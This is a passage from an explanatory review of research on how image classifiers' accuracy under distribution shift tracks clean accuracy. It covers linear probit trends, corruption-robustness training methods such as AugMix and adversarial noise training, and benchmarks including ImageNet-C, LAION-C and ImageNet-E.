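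The proof covers only linear classifiers, but in a simulation with $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) proves a related result for a broader family of shifts. For linear models trained with a penalty on large weights, error under the shift rises and falls with error on the original data. Models trained with different methods can follow different curves, so the result doesn't imply that all models fall on one line.

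The two-class model is better at explaining why the trend is straight than where the line lies. Its line always passes through the point where accuracy is 50% on both tests. The trend for corrupted ImageNet images doesn't, since AlexNet gets more than half of clean images right but only about a fifth of corrupted ones. The probit slope from AlexNet to PNASNet-5 is about 1.4, but in the two-class model a slope above 1 would mean that the shift makes the task easier.

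### Different drops on the same line

A slope of $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$ gives the following accuracies, ignoring the small error term:

| Clean accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Accuracy under the shift | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 57.0% | 3.0 points |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% | 7.8 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
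| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% | 4.2 points |

A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't prove added robustness. A model with 95% clean accuracy loses a percentage point less than one with 90%, yet both lie exactly on the line and have no effective robustness. The drop grows until clean accuracy reaches about 88% and then shrinks, so whether better models seem to lose more or less depends on the range of clean accuracies a study covers.

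Measuring the gap on the probit scale doesn't solve the problem, because the probit gap can also change with accuracy. It widens from 0.38 for the model with 90% accuracy to 0.49 for the model with 95%, even though the drop in percentage points shrinks. On a line with a slope above 1, the probit gap shrinks as accuracy rises. PNASNet-5's small probit gap on corrupted images could therefore be normal for a model with its clean accuracy.

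Distance from the line is a better measure, but it can also mislead. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses moves the model above a probit line. Suppose the 95% model answers at random on one image in nine. Its clean accuracy falls to 90% and its accuracy under the shift falls to about 83.4%, which puts it almost two points above the line even though it has become worse on both tests.

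### Departures from the line

The theorem assumes that $\Delta$ is independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows $\theta$ can point $\Delta$ against it and make the overlap as large as they want. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues shifted the data by 0.03 against one classifier, about ten times the typical overlap of a random direction when $d = 100{,}000$. This broke the linear trend, especially for the targeted classifier. Adversarial examples are also chosen against a classifier, so the theory gives no reason to expect clean accuracy to predict resistance to them.

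Pretraining can also break the independence in a way that improves accuracy under the shift. If the extra data resemble the shifted images, they contain information about $\Delta$, and the learned weights can reflect it. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a distribution close to the shifted one. Accuracy under the shift rose and clean accuracy fell, and the results for each amount of extra data fell roughly on a separate line.

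Pretraining on ImageNet has mixed effects. Pretrained networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images became more accurate but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. Those fine-tuned on wildlife photographs followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

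Models trained on captioned pictures depart from the trend more clearly. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet labels with 39 vision-language models like CLIP. The vision-language models often did better on shifted images at similar or lower ImageNet accuracy, so no single line relating ImageNet accuracy to performance on shifted images fit both groups. A single line did fit when ImageNet accuracy was replaced by the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet, where calling an ostrich a crane counts as a milder mistake than calling it a lion.

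Something similar happens in language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that pretraining data determine how a model's loss, or prediction error, on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Model size and architecture had little influence.

### Noise with the wrong shape

A line can also break without any link between the classifier and the shift. The two-class model assumes the same spread in every direction, which isn't true of photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs vary a lot in broad patterns of light and dark and much less in fine detail. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this uneven spread. Isotropic Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction, which changes the matrix to $\Sigma' = \Sigma + \sigma'^2 I$. The noise then raises the variance of a classifier's weighted sum by the factor

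$$\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma'\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta} = 1 + \frac{\sigma'^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$$

This factor depends on $\theta$, so different classifiers lose different amounts and no single slope applies to them all.

Two hypothetical classifiers with 90% clean accuracy can perform very differently under noise. One relies on a broad feature with class means of ±1.28 and a standard deviation of 1. The other relies on a fine feature with class means of ±0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each feature, the first classifier still gets 87% right, but the second falls to 60% because the noise is five times as large as its feature's usual variation. If the noise instead raised each feature's variance by a quarter, both would get 87% right and would still fall on the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy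 under noise.

Miller and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10 with real models. The $R^2$ between clean and noisy accuracy was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. The theory had predicted that the second value would be higher, and this is the best evidence that it captures something about real images. But the theory doesn't explain why fog gives an almost perfect line on the same dataset.

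In the simulation, the linear models that did best under isotropic noise were trained with a stronger penalty on the squared norm of their weights $\theta$. The penalty helps because noise does more damage when $\|\theta\|$ is large. A training choice can therefore improve accuracy on noisy images without improving clean accuracy, so models trained differently need not all fall on one rising line of noisy accuracy against clean accuracy.

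### Similar models, similar mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra start from which images each model gets right and make no assumption about bell curves. For every pair among 66 ImageNet models, they counted how often the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of the pairs. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their mistakes independently, it would happen on 14% of images. More accurate models therefore get right most of the images that less accurate models do, as well as others.

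Suppose three models classify 60%, 70% and 80% of clean images correctly, and each model gets right every image that a weaker one does. The second model then gets an extra 10% of the images right, and the third gets another 10%. If the shift makes both of these groups more common, or both rarer, by about the same factor, the two gains stay about equal and the three models stay close to a line on a plot of shifted accuracy against clean accuracy.

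This only works if the shift is mild. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, the same three models score 50%, 90% and 90% on the shifted test because the first batch has become much more common and the second has disappeared. They therefore require that, for any three models, the share of images with a given pattern of right and wrong answers does not change too much. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, these shares stay between about 0.69 and 1.38 times their original size, plus or minus less than one percentage point.

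With perfectly ordered models and a shift of that size, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Without the ordering, an equally mild shift could give the three models 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, making the middle one the worst. The theory therefore requires both the ordering and a mild shift.

Researchers can check this account on real models, but it doesn't explain why the models are so similar. Mania and Sra don't know the reason, though they suggest that training data or the type of model could be responsible. They also guess that CLIP gets different images right than earlier models do, which would let it rise above the line those models follow.

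### Weak and reversed trends

Miller and colleagues found that the correlation failed most clearly for models that check slides of breast tissue for tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. The $R^2$ between the two accuracies was about 0.40, and it rose to 0.77 when the models trained on slides with random colour changes that imitated differences between hospitals.

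Part of the scatter may come from the test, since the new hospital supplied only ten slides, each the source of many similar images. Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 tests of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a smaller set of originals. The trend was very weak with one or two originals per class and much tighter with 100 or more. A test with thousands of images can therefore give a poor estimate of the trend if they come from only a few sources.

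Trends can also reverse, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse under the shift. *ID and OOD performance are sometimes inversely correlated on real-world datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports this on several datasets. One cause is a combination of wrong labels and misleading features. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images whose labels correlated with geographic region, then tested them on images without that added correlation. When they also corrupted the training labels with probability 0.5, and the networks fitted every label, higher clean accuracy went with lower accuracy under the shift. With correct labels the trend was positive, despite the misleading regions. It was also positive, though weaker, when the networks didn't fit all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped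 early.

To fit a wrong label, a network has to use features unrelated to the true class. These features may do little harm on the original test, but a shift that changes them can change the network's answers. In a simulation with a linear model, more training data worsened performance under the shift because it also added wrong labels to memorise. This is probably a minor problem for ImageNet, which has few wrong labels.

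A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher clean accuracy do worse. On wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a selected group of about 1,000 images, or 16% of the test set. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a group that made up 77% of the test set.

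A search designed to find negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models they hadn't used in the search. The reversal on chest X-rays persisted, though it was weaker, even when the two sets of models had different architectures. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. But the size of the reversed group varies a lot between datasets, and on a test of sketches it was only 6% of the images.

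Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that on many benchmarks, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data are positively correlated because the shifts leave misleading features useful. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and prove that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the popular benchmarks they checked still show the correlation. If they are right, a strong correlation on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that accurate models would cope with a shift that separates objects from their usual backgrounds.

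## When does the link between accuracy and corruption robustness weaken?

The trend for corrupted images describes standard models, which were mostly designed for higher clean accuracy. Several researchers who worked on corrupted images directly have made networks much more robust to ImageNet-C while changing clean accuracy by only a point or two, so these networks lie well above the trend. It is less clear whether the added robustness extends beyond ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and the same is true for models trained on pictures from the web.

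### Four ways to train against corruption

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Noise, rain and snow disturb fine texture more than outlines, so a network that relies on texture should be vulnerable to them.

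Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized ImageNet to make networks rely more on shape. A program repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes unrelated to lemurs replace its fur. The researchers then trained the same ResNet-50 on different mixtures of images.

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) |
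|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized only | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Ordinary and stylized | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary and stylized, then ordinary again | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Training on both kinds of image lowered mCE by 7.4 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The network improved on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except zoom blur and brightness. Further training on ordinary images restored the clean accuracy but reversed about 60% of the improvement in mCE.

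The network trained only on stylized images is harder to judge. It classified images by shape 81% of the time, but its mCE is no better than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Both networks' errors correspond to about 39% accuracy on corrupted images. The stylized-image network loses fewer points to corruption, about 21 instead of 37, only because its accuracy on clean images is lower, at 60% instead of 76%.

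AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in *AugMix* (2019), makes varied copies of each training image without straying too far from the original. It runs the image through three separate chains, each made of one to three simple operations such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colours. It then blends the three results, using random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and blends the outcome with the original image $x$ using another random weight $m$:

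$$x_{augmix} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,chain_i(x)$$

The network sees the original and two such copies, and training penalises it for giving them different predictions. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the three sets of predicted class probabilities and $M$ is their average, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\left(KL(p_0\|M) + KL(p_1\|M) + KL(p_2\|M)\right)$$

where $L$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second penalty, and $KL$ measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another.

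AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding stylized images lowered mCE further, to 64.9%, but raised clean error to 25.2%. The standard ResNet-50 that started at 80.6% had the same clean error as the one that scored 76.7%, so retraining a standard network can shift its mCE by about 4 points, and gains are best compared within one study.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method's random chains alone cut a network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty for inconsistent predictions reduced it to 11.2%.

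The third method trains on noise. Earlier researchers had found that this helps little with anything except noise, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that the amount of noise matters. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of the images. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1, compared with 0.38 for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

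They then replaced this fixed noise with noise designed to do as much damage as possible, a method they call adversarial noise training, or ANT. A small second network, the generator, produces noise $\delta$ from a distribution $p_\phi$. Training alternates between making the noise more harmful and making the classifier $f_\theta$ withstand it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_\phi}\left[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right], \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon$$

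The fixed size $\epsilon$ stops the generator from simply adding more noise. The generator never receives the image, so it can't tailor the noise to it as ordinary adversarial attacks do. In one version the noise in each pixel is independent, while in another it can form clumps of up to 3 by 3 pixels, a little like snow. Half of each batch stays clean, and a fifth has noise from earlier states of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to it.

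DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), distorts pictures by passing them through networks that normally reproduce or sharpen them, while randomly changing the networks' weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The pictures still show the same objects, but with strange colours, smears and textures that would be hard to design by hand. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures and the originals reached an mCE of 60.4% with a clean error of 23.3%. Adding AugMix lowered mCE to 53.6% but raised clean error to 24.2%. This mCE is close to the 51.7% of the smallest Instagram-trained ResNeXt, a much larger network whose clean accuracy is more than 6 points higher.

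Rusak and colleagues compared several of these methods on ImageNet-C, all with a ResNet-50. They also reported accuracy with the test's three noise corruptions excluded, because training on noise gives a method an unfair advantage on those corruptions.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | ImageNet-C accuracy without noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
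| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 74.6 | 45.2 | 29.4 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 26.5 | 47.1 |
| ANT, clumped noise | 76.1 | 50.4 | 25.7 | 47.0 |
| ANT, clumped noise, and stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 21.5 | 50.6 |

ANT with clumped noise is the clearest exception to the trend. It raises accuracy on corrupted images by 11 points without changing clean accuracy. AugMix raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points and accuracy on corrupted images by 9.1 points. Among standard models, the same increase in clean accuracy would go with a gain of only about 2.4 points on corrupted images. The network with the lowest clean accuracy in the table has the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C.

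The gains are smaller when the noise corruptions are left out of the evaluation, especially for the two networks trained on noise, but they remain. Training on Gaussian noise adds 4.8 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions, none of which were used in that training.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on corrupted images for a larger network, as it did for a ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-152 classifies 35.0% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 45.0% for a normally trained one. Adversarial training especially reduces accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images.

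### Training images that resemble the test

All of these researchers tried to keep the test's corruptions out of training. AugMix, for instance, leaves out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and uses no noise or blur. But an operation that isn't one of the test's corruptions can still resemble one. Rusak and colleagues point out that an AugMix operation that reduces the number of colours resembles JPEG compression.

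Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this kind of resemblance predicts much of the benefit. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of distortion each and tested them on motion blur. Colour distortions didn't help, but geometric ones did, although none of them was a blur. They helped because the training procedure overlaid several shifted copies of the picture, which made it look blurred.

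To measure resemblance, they took a network trained without special distortions and recorded how a distortion $t$ changes the output $h$ of its last hidden layer, averaged over many images:

$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(t(x)) - h(x)\right]$$

Two distortions are similar if they move the output in about the same way. A training method produces many different distortions, and Mintun and colleagues measure the distance from the test corruption to the closest one in a large sample $A$:

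$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\| g(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[g(c)] \right\|$$

where the average is over random versions $c$ of the corruption. They use the closest distortion instead of the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

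The experiment covered 512 training schemes, one for each possible combination of nine basic distortions. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its error was above 0.6, so schemes that matched the corruption more closely usually had lower error. This relationship clearly failed for brightness, possibly because brightness already varies so much between pictures.

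If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard of missing squares and patterns of concentric waves. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would perform about as well on the new test, called ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They chose the ten corruptions before looking at how any of the special training methods performed.

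| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
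| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method's gain is smaller on unfamiliar corruptions. Noise in patches keeps an eighth of its gain, and AugMix keeps about 60%. Methods that produce a wide variety of distortions generally keep more, possibly because a varied set is more likely to contain something close to the unfamiliar corruption.

The averages also depend heavily on which corruptions are in the test. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 31 points on a regular wave pattern but by only about 2 on inverse sparkles. If the checkerboard and one type of noise were removed from the test, AugMix's error would be 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, and the advantage of training with noise in patches would almost disappear.

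Networks that became robust in other ways don't show this loss. Mintun and colleagues tested five whose robustness comes mainly from their architecture or from extra data, including a vision transformer and the smallest Instagram-trained ResNeXt. The ResNeXt's error was 38.1% on the old corruptions and 39.2% on the new ones, and three of the five networks did better on the new ones. This small sample suggests that robustness gained along with clean accuracy depends less on which corruptions are tested than robustness gained by training on distorted images.

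To test whether a method works on unfamiliar corruptions, researchers need a second set of corruptions that look different from the first. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions don't work well for this, because speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the main test. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions into separate validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images.

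### From corruptions to new photographs

A network could also be robust to every algorithmic corruption and still do badly on ordinary photographs from a new source. Taori and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of robustness are related, using 204 models and 213 test conditions, most of which were corruptions at one of five severities. They measured each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond what its accuracy on clean images predicts, on corruptions and on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Among models with robustness interventions or extra training data, the correlation between the two was only 0.24, so effective robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

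On ImageNetV2, though, clean accuracy predicts results almost perfectly, which leaves little variation to explain. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues highlight is 2.1 points. ImageNetV2's photographs are also mostly sharp, so there is no obvious reason why tolerance of blur or noise should help. The correlation is higher for two collections of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52, but it is −0.01 for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes.

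On frames from YouTube videos, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one and 5.4 points above the trend. The same training gave no consistent benefit on the other collections. Video frames are often compressed or slightly blurred, which may explain the difference.

Taori and colleagues caution that their result concerns an average over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predict effective robustness on new photographs better than the average does, but none predicts it consistently across all the collections. Training on brightness changes or Gaussian blur also doesn't give a network much effective robustness on those photographs.

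Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disagree with the broader conclusion that robustness to artificial changes does not carry over to real ones. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracks performance on real blur. They also built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%.

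The two groups agree on that last result. Taori and colleagues tested the same method on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. But Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found that it doesn't help everywhere. When they trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, errors roughly doubled regardless of which distortions they had used in training. Their explanation is that distorted training images help when a shift alters texture and other local detail, as paintings and blur do, but not when the objects themselves look different. Mintun and colleagues similarly suggest that gains should carry over only to real photographs that resemble the artificial corruptions.

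### Models trained on web pictures

ImageNet-C measures robustness to unfamiliar corruptions only if the model did not see similar ones in training. That was a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are fairly clean. But many recent models learn from web collections such as LAION, which contains hundreds of millions to billions of captioned pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) give three arguments in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to such models.

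First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. This shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are. Even a small number could matter, because rare examples were enough in the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur.

Their second argument is that ImageNet-C is easy for recent models. On a version with only 16 broad classes, accuracy levels off near the maximum, while the same models differ widely on new and stranger distortions. This is weaker evidence, because ImageNet-C would also be easy for a model that generalises well. The new distortions are also hard partly by design, since Li, Klein and colleagues chose the strengths so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing at the highest level.

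The third compares whole collections of images. A CLIP network turns each image into a list of features, and the Fréchet inception distance measures how far apart two collections are in the average and spread of those features. The distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new distortions, so ImageNet-C is closer to what these models learn from, at least as measured by CLIP features.

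Together, the arguments make it very likely that web-trained models have learned from corruptions like ImageNet-C's, but they don't establish how much of the models' robustness comes from this. Finding out would require retraining the models without the blurred, noisy and compressed pictures in their training data.

The new benchmark, LAION-C, applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, which makes about 131,000 images. It uses only 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that models can be compared with people. Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

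| Distortion | What it does | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 98.6 |
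| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with patches of other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models do about as well as the best people on the first three distortions and much better on the last three. EVA, a very large vision transformer, gets 67.5% right on average across all six, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. Since nobody trained these models on mosaics or stickers, their robustness can't come only from having seen the test's distortions before. Li, Klein and colleagues agree, and conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected images.

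However, these scores may not reflect better object recognition. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models sometimes classify images using the bits of background still visible. Models and people also make rather different mistakes.

LAION-C's six distortions leave usable information in most pictures, so low scores on it are mostly failures of the models. When Li, Klein and colleagues trained one large vision transformer on distorted ImageNet photographs, its average accuracy on the six distortions rose from about 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed above 99%.

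### Does clean accuracy still predict the order?

On ImageNet-C, most of the models average close to or above 60% accuracy, and their accuracy falls slowly as the corruption gets stronger. On LAION-C, accuracy falls steeply and varies more between models. Among nine models pretrained on LAION, the standard deviation of accuracy on LAION-C was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other tests of distribution shift. Some of that spread may come from differences in distortion strength as well as differences between models.

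Li, Klein and colleagues list clean accuracy and LAION-C accuracy for 16 models, including these:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 Large | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| EVA Giant | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| Vision transformer, huge | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| BEiT-v2 Large | 87.4 | 47.7 |
| Vision transformer, base, 16-pixel patches | 85.5 | 47.1 |
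| Vision transformer, base, 32-pixel patches | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 82.3 | 33.2 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.3 | 20.0 |

Clean accuracy predicts the models' ranking on LAION-C very well. In 110 of the 118 pairs of models with different clean accuracies, the model with higher clean accuracy also does better on LAION-C. A linear fit across the 16 models explains about 90% of the variation in LAION-C accuracy ($r^2 \approx 0.90$), similar to the figure for older standard models on corrupted images. The link between clean accuracy and accuracy on distorted images therefore holds for distortions that are probably new to the models.

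Training data could explain some of this pattern. The ten most accurate models all used training data beyond the standard ImageNet training set, and the other six did not. But the pattern also holds among those ten, with 38 of 44 pairs in the expected order and an $r^2$ of about 0.82.

Models with almost the same clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness. The two base-sized vision transformers differ by 0.1 points on clean images and by 10.7 on LAION-C. They differ in both patch size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe is almost 4 points more accurate than DenseNet-161 on clean images but no better on distorted ones. Accuracy on individual distortions also tracks clean accuracy less closely than the average across distortions does. In 11 of the 44 pairs among the top ten models, the model with higher clean accuracy does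 worse on mosaics.

ImageNet-C scores also predict LAION-C scores reasonably well. Across 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two tests have a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.66, which means they rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Li, Klein and colleagues stress the disagreements, which matter to someone choosing between two strong models. But if models did well on ImageNet-C mostly because they were familiar with its corruptions, one would expect the two rankings to be much less similar.

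### Does it matter how a model became robust?

One reply to the objection is that training on corrupted images is a legitimate way to make a model robust. People also learn to recognise things in fog by seeing them in fog. A company that needs a classifier for cheap cameras cares whether it works on blurred images, and a model trained on millions of them is a sensible choice.

The reply is right for that purpose, and a high ImageNet-C score is useful whatever produced it. But a score that depends on familiar corruptions is poor evidence of robustness to unfamiliar ones. AugMix and ANT, for example, keep only part of their gains when tested on ImageNet-C-bar. Familiarity with the corruptions also complicates the link between accuracy and robustness. If larger and more varied training data improve clean accuracy and also happen to contain more corrupted pictures, accuracy and robustness will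 rise together even if better classification does not itself improve robustness.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can be robust to some corruptions but not others after training on web data. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that these models often cope with severe noise and compression, yet lose up to 34 points of accuracy on resampled or slightly warped images. Training on many noisy and compressed images but few warped ones would explain this pattern, though the finding doesn't prove that explanation. It also undermines an assumption behind ImageNet-C's severity levels, that images which look worse to people are harder for models.

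Mild corruption can raise a model's accuracy, partly because unstable wrong answers flip to right ones. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, which tested 13 such models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, across 19 types of corruption. In other cases, a model kept its answer but gave it a lower probability. The test uses pictures chosen because their answers are sensitive to corruption, so these effects are probably smaller on ordinary pictures. Still, predictions can become less reliable even when accuracy drops only slightly or rises.

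## Do more accurate models cope better when an object's background, size or position is edited?

More accurate models also recognise more of the edited animals in ImageNet-E, and they lose less accuracy when the images are edited.

Li and colleagues found that more accurate models cope better with changes to an object's attributes. In their results, they write that robustness to these changes "is improved along with improvements in terms of clean accuracy". Their abstract gives a different impression. There they present object attributes as a departure from research on corruptions and stress that most models are sensitive to them.

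### How the editing works

Li and colleagues built the dataset by making 11 edited versions of each of 4,352 photographs of animals in 373 ImageNet classes, for a total of 47,872 images. The file names printed beside their examples are those of ImageNet validation images, so the classifiers had not been trained on these photographs.

Each edit needs a mask that marks the animal's pixels. The masks come from ImageNet-S, a dataset from *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021). People made them by outlining the objects in ImageNet pictures with about 400 to 500 points each. When four annotators outlined the same 100 pictures, their masks overlapped by 98.7% on average, and by 93.4% for objects that filled less than 5% of the picture.

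A diffusion model then does the redrawing. This is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. To make training examples, researchers mix a picture $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the step $t$ increases, so later steps contain more noise and less of the image. The network learns to estimate the noise, and removing a little of it at a time turns pure noise into a new image. Li and colleagues instead start from a real photograph with limited noise added, so the result stays fairly close to the original.

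For a background edit, they add 50 steps' worth of noise and then repeat four operations until it is gone:

1. Estimate the finished picture $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy one.
2. Measure how complex $\hat{x}_0$ is, and find the direction in which its pixels would have to change to make it more complex.
3. Remove some of the noise, and push the picture along that direction by an amount that depends on a number $\lambda$.
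4. Put the animal back, using the original photograph with a matching amount of noise.

The measure of complexity comes from the Fourier transform, which writes a picture as a sum of waves. Coarse waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and fine waves describe edges and texture. Complexity is the total strength, or amplitude, of all the waves:

$$L_c = \sum |A(F(x))|$$

where $F$ is the transform and $A$ takes the amplitudes. A $\lambda$ of 20 gives a busier background and a $\lambda$ of −20 a plainer one. Li and colleagues first tried counting only the fine waves, but the diffusion model then tended to produce noise instead of texture.

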